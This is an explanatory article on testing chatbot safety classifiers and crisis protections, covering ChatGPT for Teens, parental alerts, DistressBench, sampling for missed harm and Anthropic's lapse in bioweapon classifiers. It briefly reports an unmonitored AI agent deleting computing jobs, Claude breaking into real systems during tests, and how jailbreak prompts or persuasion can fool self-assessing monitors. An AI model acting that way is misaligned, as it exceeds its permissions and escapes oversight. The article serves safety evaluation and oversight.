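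As enacted, neither law requires an operator to have a person review the conversation, alert a relative or call the police. The laws also don't set a minimum recall or a maximum false-alarm rate. New York's standard is "reasonable efforts". California requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thinking but doesn't specify how well they have to work. An operator whose classifier misses half the people at risk could argue that it complies with both laws, and a court would have to decide what counts as reasonable.

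From July 2027, California's operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. If every flag triggered one referral, the classifier in the example would produce 11,335 referrals in a week. The state could not tell from that count that 9,985 of them went to people who showed no signs of suicidal planning, or that 150 people who did show signs received no referral.

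## Testing the finished chatbot from outside

Journalists, regulators and parents' groups can't see a company's scores, thresholds or flags, but they can open an account, type messages, and record the product's reply and whether it shows a helpline banner, ends the chat or emails a parent. This tests the whole chain, including steps that no classifier test set covers, such as delivering the email.

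### Setting up the test

Many protections depend on the account, so the tester has to choose its stated age, its settings, whether it is free or paid, and whether a parent has linked to it. The account's history matters too. New accounts are easy to compare with each other, but the chatbot may treat a teenager who has used it for months differently.

Testers can also skip the app and send messages through the interface that companies offer to developers. This is cheap and easy to automate, but it leaves out banners, parental alerts and account settings. The research organisation Transluce compared the two routes as part of an August 2026 evaluation of more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 variants of AI models, using special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Apart from the banners, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps. Testing through the developer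 interface therefore seems to be a fair guide to a chatbot's replies, but not to the app features around them.

Testers can script the conversation or improvise it. A script lets them send identical messages to several products, or to one product before and after a change, but they can't react to the replies. When improvising, the tester plays a character and responds as that person might. Trained psychologists do this in mPACT, a test by the company Mpathic. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), most models handled explicit risk fairly well, but almost all had trouble with subtler signs. AI labs pay Mpathic to help improve their models, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

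Clinicians should decide which messages call for help before anyone sees the replies, so that a well-written reply can't lower the standard. Testers should also send each message several times. If a chatbot leaves out a needed helpline in 10% of its replies to a message, a single run will probably miss the problem, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When testers compare results before and after a change, running the whole set twice before the change shows how much the results vary on their own.

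### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

The fullest public example is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, first tested ChatGPT on teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August. OpenAI announced the teen version on 18 August, and the institute repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September. It used more than 4,000 prompts, split about evenly between the two rounds.

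The mental-health part had 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, then recorded what each reply contained:

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
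| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Treating the two rounds as independent samples of 201 replies each gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percentage points for both the fall in hotline mentions and the fall in referrals to professionals. Both falls are probably real, but the fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance.

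The psychiatrists judged whether a prompt warranted some kind of crisis resource, so a reply that sends a teenager with an eating disorder to a paediatrician may be right even if it doesn't mention a hotline. The most direct measure of failure is therefore the share of replies that offered none of the three resources, which was 23% before the launch and 26% after it. This makes the assessment stronger evidence of a lasting weakness than of a sharp decline.

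The hotline figures also varied greatly by topic:

| Topic | Hotline named before launch | Hotline named after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

In both rounds, 88% of replies on suicide and self-harm offered some resource, below the institute's 95% threshold. ChatGPT also offered unneeded crisis resources in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD.

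Other changes affected how useful the replies were. Before the launch, nearly all the replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often one that checked whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, 13% of replies contained a question. Replies became about half as long, but their reading level on the same prompts rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. Even so, the institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food.

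ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role play in both rounds. It was less firm when the request was indirect. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner would. It also said it would not act out a scene in which someone threatens herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence.

Some faults would not have appeared in any test of a single component. During an escalating conversation about psychosis, the app interrupted to ask which of two replies the tester preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating. The quiet hours that parents can set depended on the device's time zone, which a teenager can change.

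The comparison cannot show that the teen settings caused the changes, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the same months. The request to choose between two replies suggests that the company was running experiments on some of the test accounts, so testers may have been using slightly different products. The institute did not measure how well its raters agreed, and it tested only from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area.

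### Counting the alerts to parents

OpenAI says it may notify a linked parent when its systems detect a high-risk situation. To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent account. Testers played four teenagers aged 13 to 17, who were suicidal, self-harming, restricting food or purging. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every one included an explicit disclosure, but no alerts arrived.

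The institute did receive alerts during its standard tests, which ran for weeks. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the number as two, while Fowler, who works at the institute, gives it as four. Both are correct, because the smaller number covers only the period after the launch:

| Test | Prompts | Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
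|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linked account, before launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Another linked account, after launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |
| More than a dozen new linked accounts | Timed conversations | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | 0 | No alert |

Three of the four alerts concerned suicide or self-harm, and one concerned disordered eating. OpenAI did not switch on eating-disorder alerts until 10 September, so the earlier round could not have produced any.

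Alerts are better counted by account than by prompt, because a parent needs one timely alert, not 251. Two alerts in 450 prompts would imply a recall below 1%, but both long-running accounts eventually produced an alert, while none of the new ones did. The delay matters more than the number of alerts. Alerts came much faster after the launch, although two before and two after are too few to establish an improvement. None of the post-launch alerts gave the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old.

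The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than on the severity of a disclosure. That would leave a teenager who has only ever asked about homework unprotected the first time they mention suicide. But the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that every explicit prompt has the same small chance of triggering an alert, regardless of history. If that chance were 1%, an account that sent 251 such prompts would have a 92% chance of at least one alert, and an account that sent 15 would have a 14% chance. Twelve accounts that sent 15 each would produce no alerts about one time in six.

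A better test would send the same disclosure from new accounts, accounts with months of homework questions, and accounts with weeks of messages expressing distress, then compare the alerts. If account history matters, only the last group should trigger alerts reliably.

### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI disputed the findings on alerts. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), it said that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls had finished activating. While reviewing a draft of the assessment, the company told the institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It later added this to its help page.

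The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation, and Fowler writes that the failures continued well beyond the activation period. But the institute does not say how many accounts were in each group. If 12 accounts had been active, receiving no alerts would be consistent with a system that notifies parents in up to 22% of such cases. If only four had been active, the figure could be as high as 53%.

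OpenAI's objection therefore weakens the test of new accounts but doesn't show that the alerts work. The three-hour delay is also a gap in protection. A parent who links an account because of something they saw that evening gets no alerts during that time, and had little way of knowing this until OpenAI updated its help page. Testers could have avoided the dispute by waiting a day after linking the accounts.

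Fried (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* that OpenAI said its own larger data showed an increase in crisis hotline resources displayed to users under 18. This doesn't necessarily contradict the institute, which measured the share of replies that named a hotline when a psychiatrist thought some resource was needed. The number of displays can rise because more teenagers use ChatGPT or because the system shows hotlines to more people who don't need them. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the share the institute measured, but for real conversations.

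The institute's funders include companies whose products it evaluates, and ABC News reports that OpenAI is one of them. The institute says it has complete editorial independence and that OpenAI could comment on the draft only to correct facts. OpenAI's funding evidently did not secure a favourable rating. But Common Sense Media is also an advocacy group and used the assessment to urge OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT, so its published methods are a better reason to trust the assessment than its independence is.

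### Finding the stage that failed

If a teenager discloses a plan and the parent hears nothing, the classifier may have missed the message. It may also have flagged it, only for a reviewer to decide against an alert or for the email to fail. From outside, all three look the same. What a tester can work out depends on the design:

| Design | Poor reply by the chatbot | Classifier miss | Flag without action |
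|---|---|---|---|
| Messages through the developer interface | Visible | Usually hidden, because the app's banners and alerts are absent | Hidden |
| Conversations in the app, with banners recorded | Visible | Suggested by a missing banner | Suggested if a banner appears but nothing stronger ever follows |
| Linked accounts, with alerts recorded | Visible | Possible if no alert arrives | Equally possible if no alert arrives |
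| A user's own report to the company | Not tested | Not tested | Suggested if the company never responds |

Testers can narrow down why an alert is missing by recording banners and alerts together. A banner with no alert suggests that some classifier detected the danger and that the failure came later. Testers can also include a message that has triggered an alert before. If it triggers one again on the same account, linking and delivery both work, so an earlier missing alert was probably due to a classifier miss or a decision not to act.

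Human review complicates these tests, because a reviewer at OpenAI who sees a test account posing as a 13-year-old describe symptoms of a dozen different conditions may correctly guess that nobody is in danger. Realistic accounts that each describe one problem consistently reduce this risk. Each test that reaches a reviewer also takes time away from real cases, which is a reason to keep such tests small.

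A banner is usually the clearest outward sign of a classifier's decision, because it is separate from the chatbot's reply. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, describes a peer-reviewed test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner for only 4 of 14 fictional patients with suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 58%, but even 58% would be poor, since showing a banner has so little downside.

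Testers can also measure recognition and response separately by asking a model to do each task on its own. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study since published in a peer-reviewed journal, did this with three small or older models, including GPT-5 nano, using more than 2,000 user messages that covered six kinds of crisis. Each model classified the crisis and also wrote a reply, which the researchers rated on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate. Classifying a crisis correctly did not guarantee a suitable reply. The models handled indirect signs of risk poorly and often used stock phrases that did not fit the user's situation.

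The last row of the table requires no classifier. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's reporting form for users in the European Union. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The company may have acted on some reports without replying, but a child who gets no reply has no reason to report again.

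### Recognising a crisis without giving complete help

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) closely examines the chatbot's reply. The test, from the AI data company Scale AI, contains 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The user writes once in 299 of the conversations and three times in nearly all the others.

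Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 criteria, such as naming a particular crisis service, and clinicians weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by importance. A reply's score is the weight of the criteria it satisfies divided by the total weight. If the criteria have weights of 20, 10 and 10, a reply that satisfies the first two scores 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. Three language models judge each criterion by majority vote. They agreed with individual clinicians slightly more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another (average kappa of 0.73 versus 0.64).

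The best of 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Reference answers that the clinicians had written with the criteria in front of them scored 98.7%. Models did best on criteria that only required them to avoid something. The median model satisfied 98.2% of the weighted criteria for not moralising and 94.5% of those for avoiding harmful content, but 70.3% of those for pointing the user to practical help and 46.0% of those for calming the situation. A test that counted only harmful replies would have missed most of these failures.

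The most quoted result is that models recognised the crisis but failed on resources in 35.3% of cases. This means that in 12,824 of the 36,337 conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the resources or safety steps that the clinicians had specified. A reply that gave a general crisis line could still count as a failure if it left out a more suitable service.

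To see what the failures contained, Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them at random:

| Help offered | Share of the 200 failures | Implied share of all recognised crises |
|---|---|---|
| No route to human help anywhere in the conversation | 5.5% | About 2% |
| No route to human help in the final reply | 18% | About 6% |
| At least one required resource or step missing | 100% | 35.3% |

The 2% is the closest figure to "recognised the crisis but gave no referral". The 6% includes conversations in which the chatbot had mentioned a helpline earlier and did not repeat it, which is much less serious. Even 2% is not negligible for people at risk of suicide, but it describes a different problem from the headline. Most models do refer the user to somebody, but the referral is often too general.

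The model met every recognition criterion in only 36,337 conversations, about 68% of those scored. Some replies that missed a criterion may still have been good, because the clinicians disagreed about whether a chatbot has to name the user's distress or can show that it has understood in other ways.

Longer replies also scored better. The leading model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and a simple adjustment for length moved that model from first place to seventh. Some of the extra length is useful, since a safety plan takes space. But the criteria reward including everything, and a person in crisis may not read a reply that long.

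*DistressBench* accesses the models through a developer interface, so it can't test an app's banners or alerts. It did expose one fault that looks like a poorly targeted filter. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, and a test that rewards refusals would have scored each of these as a success. The model returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

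Rein and colleagues also tried to find the turn at which each longer conversation went wrong. They gave up because the clinicians' labels for individual turns agreed barely better than chance (kappa of about 0.03), although the same clinicians agreed fairly well about final replies. When testing parental alerts, clinicians may likewise agree that a parent should have heard something by the end of a conversation without agreeing on when, so testers can safely call an alert 20 minutes late only if the disclosure was explicit.

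### Why 41% is not the rate for real children

In November 2026 CCDH published *Safety Not Found*, a test of ChatGPT's protections for children. Researchers posed as children, and 41% of ChatGPT's replies were harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The share rose to 82% when they tried simple ways around the safeguards. ChatGPT recommended methods of self-harm and wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. It failed to notify parents almost every time the child appeared to be in crisis.

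That last finding matches the Youth AI Safety Institute's, which makes it harder to dismiss, although the activation delay could have affected both. The institute and CCDH seem to disagree on harmful replies. The institute found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but weeks later CCDH counted two harmful replies in every five. The groups used different prompts and defined "harmful" differently, and either difference can change the rate greatly.

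Slingshot AI's tests of ChatGPT 5.2 show how much the results depend on the prompts. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that the model did well on direct questions about suicide, recognising the risk and pointing to crisis resources. On CCDH's subtler prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs, 42% of its replies were harmful. Slingshot makes a competing chatbot, Ash, which it scored at 6%, so its comparison between the products deserves some suspicion. This conflict of interest matters less for the gap between the two sets of prompts, since both results are for ChatGPT.

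The rate among real users is an average over everything they ask:

overall rate = Σ (share of conversations of each kind × harmful-reply rate for that kind)

CCDH's test estimates how often harmful replies occur in conversations like its own, but not how common such conversations are. If one teenage conversation in 1,000 resembled those in the test, and no others produced harmful replies, the overall rate would be 0.041%. If one in 100 did, it would be 0.41%. For a child who has such conversations, the relevant risk is much closer to 41%. The overall rate could also be higher than 0.41%, because harmful replies may occur in kinds of conversation that the test's designers did not think of.

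Repeating the prompts doesn't solve this. For its 2025 study, CCDH wrote 60 prompts for three invented teenagers and sent each one 20 times through the developer interface. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* reports that 53% of the 1,200 replies were harmful. As in the tests of Ash, the total overstates the evidence because the prompts were repeated. The margin of error could be as wide as 13 percentage points, compared with 3 if the replies were independent, and neither margin accounts for campaigners having chosen the prompts.

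Chosen prompts are much better for comparing versions of a product. CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026) report that 53% of GPT-5's replies and 43% of GPT-4's were harmful on prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. A company can learn from such a result that an update made one kind of conversation worse, even if nobody knows how common that kind is. A single harmful reply to a simulated 13-year-old also disproves a claim that the safeguards always work.

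To turn these results into a rate for real users, testers need to know how often real conversations resemble the test. Transluce used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental-health support to make its 157 simulated users more realistic. But it deliberately included many difficult edge cases, so its percentages aren't rates among real users either. Measuring those rates requires a sample of the company's own traffic.

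## Finding missed harm after launch

Reviewers can count the false alarms in a company's log of flagged conversations, but they can't use the log to tell how much harm the classifier misses, because missed conversations never enter it. To estimate that, the company can sample its own traffic.

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations in a month. The classifier flags 20,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 6,000 as harmful, so precision is 30%. Recall is 100% if the classifier missed nothing and 10% if it missed 54,000 harmful conversations, but the log looks the same in both cases. The company therefore needs a second source of evidence, such as people who read unflagged conversations, another detector, or a report from someone who was harmed.

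The log does help with one kind of missed harm, which is harm that was correctly flagged but that a reviewer or a second model dismissed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's reviewers dismissed some automated flags as false positives, which left faulty training tasks in use for too long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes a similar loss in the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. The system's second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the correct flags. Neither example involves consumer chats, but a moderation team can make the same mistake.

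Checking whether reviewers dismissed harmful conversations takes little work. In the example, reviewers dismissed 14,000 flags. If a second team rereads 500 of these at random and finds that 10 are harmful, the reviewers probably dismissed about 280 harmful conversations.

### Reading a sample of unflagged conversations

The other 9,980,000 conversations have no flag. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and find three that are harmful. The estimate takes three steps:

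1. The share of unflagged conversations that are harmful is 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%.
2. Applied to all 9,980,000, that share gives about 3,000 misses.
3. The classifier caught 6,000 of about 9,000 harmful conversations, so its recall is about 67%.

Three is a small number to build on, because another random sample could easily have contained one harmful conversation or six. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 620 misses to 8,750, so recall could be anywhere from 41% to 91%. The table shows how the result changes with the number of conversations read:

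| Unflagged conversations read | Harmful ones found | Misses, 95% interval | Recall, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 to 3,680 | 62% to 100% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 620 to 8,750 | 41% to 91% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 2,020 to 4,270 | 58% to 75% |

(These intervals are two-sided, so the upper limit in the first row is a little higher than the rule of three would give.)

A sample can contain no harm even if the classifier misses more than a third of harmful conversations. At five minutes per conversation, one full-time reader would need about five months to read 10,000 conversations and more than four years to read 100,000.

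Labelling errors can greatly distort the result, as they can in a test set. If the reader wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, about ten false positives are added to the three real finds, and recall appears to be 32%. A second reader can correct this by checking only those 13 conversations. To find harmful conversations that the first reader marked as harmless, however, the second reader would have to reread at least some of the other 9,987.

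A company can use a random sample to estimate how many harmful conversations its classifier misses, but reviewers will find very few of them this way. In the example, they found three of about 3,000 harmful conversations, so the review did not make the people in the rest any safer. A company can find more by reading a larger share of the conversations where misses are likely, such as those with scores just below the threshold.

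Anthropic uses uneven sampling to monitor its own staff's AI agents. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one automated monitor checks 25% of the interactions in which a coding agent might do something with serious effects, 0.2% of other traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. Anyone who estimates a total from such a sample must weight each find by the inverse of its group's sampling rate. One find represents 4 cases in the 25% group, 500 in the 0.2% group, and about 5,000 in the 0.02% group, so a single find in the traffic that seemed safest can change the estimate substantially.

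Sampling also depends on the company having kept the conversations, and Anthropic has agreed to retain nothing for some business customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for these customers that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. It was released as a public beta in November. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days for its most capable models, partly because the separate steps of a cyberattack can each look harmless.

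Longer retention and more reading both reduce users' privacy. In the example, strangers read 9,997 harmless conversations that no classifier had flagged. The audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash avoided part of this problem by using only conversations from people who had agreed to it. But people who refuse may write about different things, so the miss rate could be higher among them.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

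A second detector can cover far more conversations than human readers can. If it works independently of the first, the overlap between what the two find can be used to estimate how much harm both missed. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one detector finds 600 harmful conversations, another finds 500, and 400 of these are the same conversations. The first detector caught 400 of the second one's 500, which suggests that its recall is 80%. If 600 is 80% of the total, the total is 750. In general:

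total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

The two detectors found 700 different conversations (600 + 500 − 400), so both missed about 50. People have to confirm each flagged conversation before including it in the formula. If each detector also raised 100 false alarms that the other did not, and nobody removed them, the estimate would be 700 × 600 ÷ 400, or 1,050, instead of 750.

The method assumes that a conversation the first detector misses is no harder for the second. Moderation classifiers seldom satisfy this, because they tend to share blind spots. Suppose there are really 1,000 harmful conversations, and in 250 of them the user expresses distress so indirectly that neither detector notices:

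| | Plain language | Indirect language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Finds by detector A | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Finds by detector B | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Finds by both | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The counts are the same as before, so the formula still gives 750, but that estimate now covers only the harmful conversations in plain language. Both detectors missed 300 harmful conversations rather than 50, and detector A's recall is 60% rather than 80%. The usual 95% confidence interval, about 731 to 769, does not reflect this error because it accounts for chance but not for a type of conversation that both detectors miss.

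Detectors that specialise in different harms push the estimate upward. If A and B had found only 100 of the same conversations, the formula would give a total of 3,000, even though there might be only the 1,000 they had found between them.

Child sexual abuse material is an extreme case. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic submitted 12,614 reports based on hash matching and 2,018 based on a classifier for new material. By definition, the classifier's reports concern files that did not match the hash list, so the two sets of reports do not overlap and the formula would divide by zero. The two counts record what Anthropic detected but cannot be used to estimate what it missed.

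Reports from users or their relatives can make a better second detector, because they don't depend on how a language model reads a sentence. The company should also have people read a random sample of the conversations that neither detector flagged. In the example, the formula predicts 50 harmful conversations among them, and a sample large enough to distinguish 50 from 300 would reveal the blind spot. But if those 50 or 300 were spread over millions of conversations, no affordable sample would be large enough. In that case, the company should treat the two-detector estimate as a minimum, at least when the detectors are similar.

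### Asking the chatbot to assess its own conversation

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a second detector that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to consider whether the conversation is safe. Claude's assessment covers five points:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
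- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- the reason for the assessment, in one sentence

Having Claude assess a conversation right after it replies takes little extra compute, because the system can reuse the stored results of processing that conversation. A separate guard model would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning. The assessment comes too late to stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, but it can flag the conversation for a reviewer or affect how the company treats the account.

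On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a prompted language model, so the 78% measures agreement with another classifier and may differ from recall, the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment flags.

Suppose that the stronger classifier finds 80% of harmful conversations and that all its flags are correct. Self-assessment then catches 78% of that 80%, plus some unknown part of the 20% that the stronger classifier missed. Self-assessment's true recall is therefore between 62%, if it catches none of the missed conversations, and 82%, if it catches all of them. The lower end is more likely, because two language models that read the same text probably miss some of the same harmful conversations.

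Using the stronger classifier as the reference can also understate how well self-assessment works. If self-assessment correctly flags a conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison will count that flag as a false alarm. People have to read the conversations on which the two disagree to tell correct flags from mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and that the company has used the results to improve its other classifiers. This is better evidence for the method than the 78%, because it shows self-assessment adds something to the existing layers. It also confirms those layers were missing harm on a large scale, which Anthropic could not have learned from the log of flags.

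At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service with 10 million conversations would get about 100,000 false alarms, so the method's usefulness depends heavily on whether the priority score puts the worst cases first. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as a response to misuse such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, where a user asks for something harmful. A suicidal user may ask for nothing harmful, so an operator who wants to use the method to find self-harm cases has to measure its recall on them separately.

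The main objection to self-assessment is that the chatbot is judging its own work. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) argues that a prompt that persuades Claude to help with a harmful request may also persuade it that the conversation was safe. A small moderation model understands less of the context, but the prompt has not misled it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both, using self-assessment for subtle patterns across many turns alongside fixed controls that the model's reasoning cannot override.

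The objection is sound, but self-assessment can still be useful. *Between Help and Harm* found that a model can recognise a crisis and still reply badly, so it may also recognise a harmful conversation just after mishandling it. The assessment records whether Claude refused, so a tester can measure how often this happens by calculating recall separately for the requests that Claude answered.

A company can also look for misuse without classifying conversations one by one. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes Clio, a tool that extracts features from each conversation with Claude and looks for trends, much as Google tracks what people search for. Anthropic can use it to notice new kinds of misuse. Such a tool suits misuse that many accounts repeat, such as a spam campaign, but is much less likely to reveal one person in danger whose conversation is unlike any other.

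### Eleven months without a classifier

All these methods assume that the classifier is running. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that classifiers had not run on part of the company's traffic for eleven months.

Anthropic uses blocking classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). About 50,000 people used these platforms, generating around 133 million exchanges.

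The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Dangerous requests would therefore have gone through, and reviewers could have found them only by going back to the raw transcripts. Because the log would have been empty either way, it could not show whether anyone had misused the system.

No alert revealed the gap during those eleven months. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosures, points out that the company's automatic detection systems were almost never the first to reveal the disclosed failures. In another case, an unmonitored AI agent deleted many computing jobs, and Anthropic learned about the agent from the damage, according to ai.rud.is. OpenAI's detection of returning users similarly failed to catch the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

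Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on the contractor platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and found no concerning misuse.

This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the 62 would not include harmful transcripts that Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample would hardly help. If reviewers had read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 40,000 harmful ones among the 133 million. Random sampling works for harms that occur thousands of times a month, but it gives almost no assurance about a harm so serious that one case matters.

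Anthropic's case therefore rests partly on its belief that a chatbot could give meaningful help with building a weapon only through repeated conversations over several weeks, which would give a detector many chances. If Sonnet 5 caught only half of all harmful exchanges, a person who had 20 of them would escape detection about once in a million times, provided the errors were independent. They may not be, since someone who disguises one request well will probably disguise the next. The blogger thezvi also doubts that repeated conversations are necessary, because a single answer could be enough for someone stuck on one step.

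The gap affected contractors, so it is not evidence that ordinary Claude users lacked these classifiers. But the people with access were not a small, trusted group. Outside vendors had vetted them, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Its previous risk report, from February, did not consider the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised its February rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

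Better testing of the classifier would not have prevented any of this, because tests that show a classifier works cannot show that every route to the model passes through it. Anthropic published a report on its new safeguards in May 2025, the month the gap began. The report covered automated evaluations, human red-teaming and a bug bounty, which are all tests of this kind.

### Checks for silent failures

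Several routine checks could have revealed the gap sooner, but no single check covers every kind of failure:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | A classifier that is switched off, disconnected or blind to a known pattern | Misses on patterns that nobody thought to plant |
| Alarm for missing flags | A classifier that stops, or a route that never produces flags | A miss rate that has always been high |
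| Drift tests | A change in the classifier or in what users write | Misses that were there from the start |
| User reports | Harm that somebody noticed and chose to report | Harm that users hide or don't recognise |
| Appeals | False alarms that led to a visible action | Misses |
| Outside audit | Gaps and mistakes that the company has overlooked | Anything outside the audit's scope |

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends feeding known violations into a safeguard at regular intervals and treating the safeguard as broken if one gets through. For a moderation classifier, the operator can send a few clearly violating messages every hour. If a working classifier catches each one 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will miss five in a row only once in 100,000 attempts, so five straight misses almost certainly mean that something has failed.

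The planted messages have to enter where real users' messages enter, on every route to the model. Tests run only through the consumer app would have passed every day while the contractor platforms had no protection. The type of account also matters, because companies often give test accounts special settings, and a special setting caused Anthropic's gap. A test account could be exempt from a classifier that works for everyone else, or protected by one that is switched off for others. It is safest to send the messages from accounts that the whole system treats as ordinary, and to have the company intercept any resulting alert before it reaches a parent or the police.

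Operators can measure how many harmful cases reviewers miss by adding planted conversations to their queue. Planted conversations don't replace sampling, whether they test reviewers or the classifier, because a classifier that catches every plainly harmful message may still miss indirect ones.

Old incidents can be used in place of planted test cases to check whether a new search finds them again, but there are usually too few. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

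The search found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence that it would find unknown ones. The result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%, by the same calculation as for a test set. All four incidents came from tests built by a single outside partner, so an incident of a different kind might be harder to find.

### Alarms when flags stop

An operator that knows how many flags to expect can notice when they stop. The classifier in the example flags two conversations in every 1,000, so it should raise about ten flags in 5,000 conversations. If the classifier is working, the chance of no flags is about 1 in 22,000. At 10 million conversations a month, 5,000 pass through in about 20 minutes, so an alarm could sound within half an hour of a complete failure.

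An alarm triggered by a sudden fall in flags would not have detected Anthropic's gap, because the classifiers had never run on the contractor platforms and there was no earlier level to fall from. The operator needs an expected minimum number of flags for each route, including new ones. The later review found 440 high-risk transcripts from outside Anthropic's own teams, about 40 a month. Even if the live classifiers would have flagged only a quarter of these, a month without any flags should have looked odd. Most of the transcripts came from red-teaming, which tends to happen in bursts, so one month without flags might have been genuine, but several in a row would have been hard to explain.

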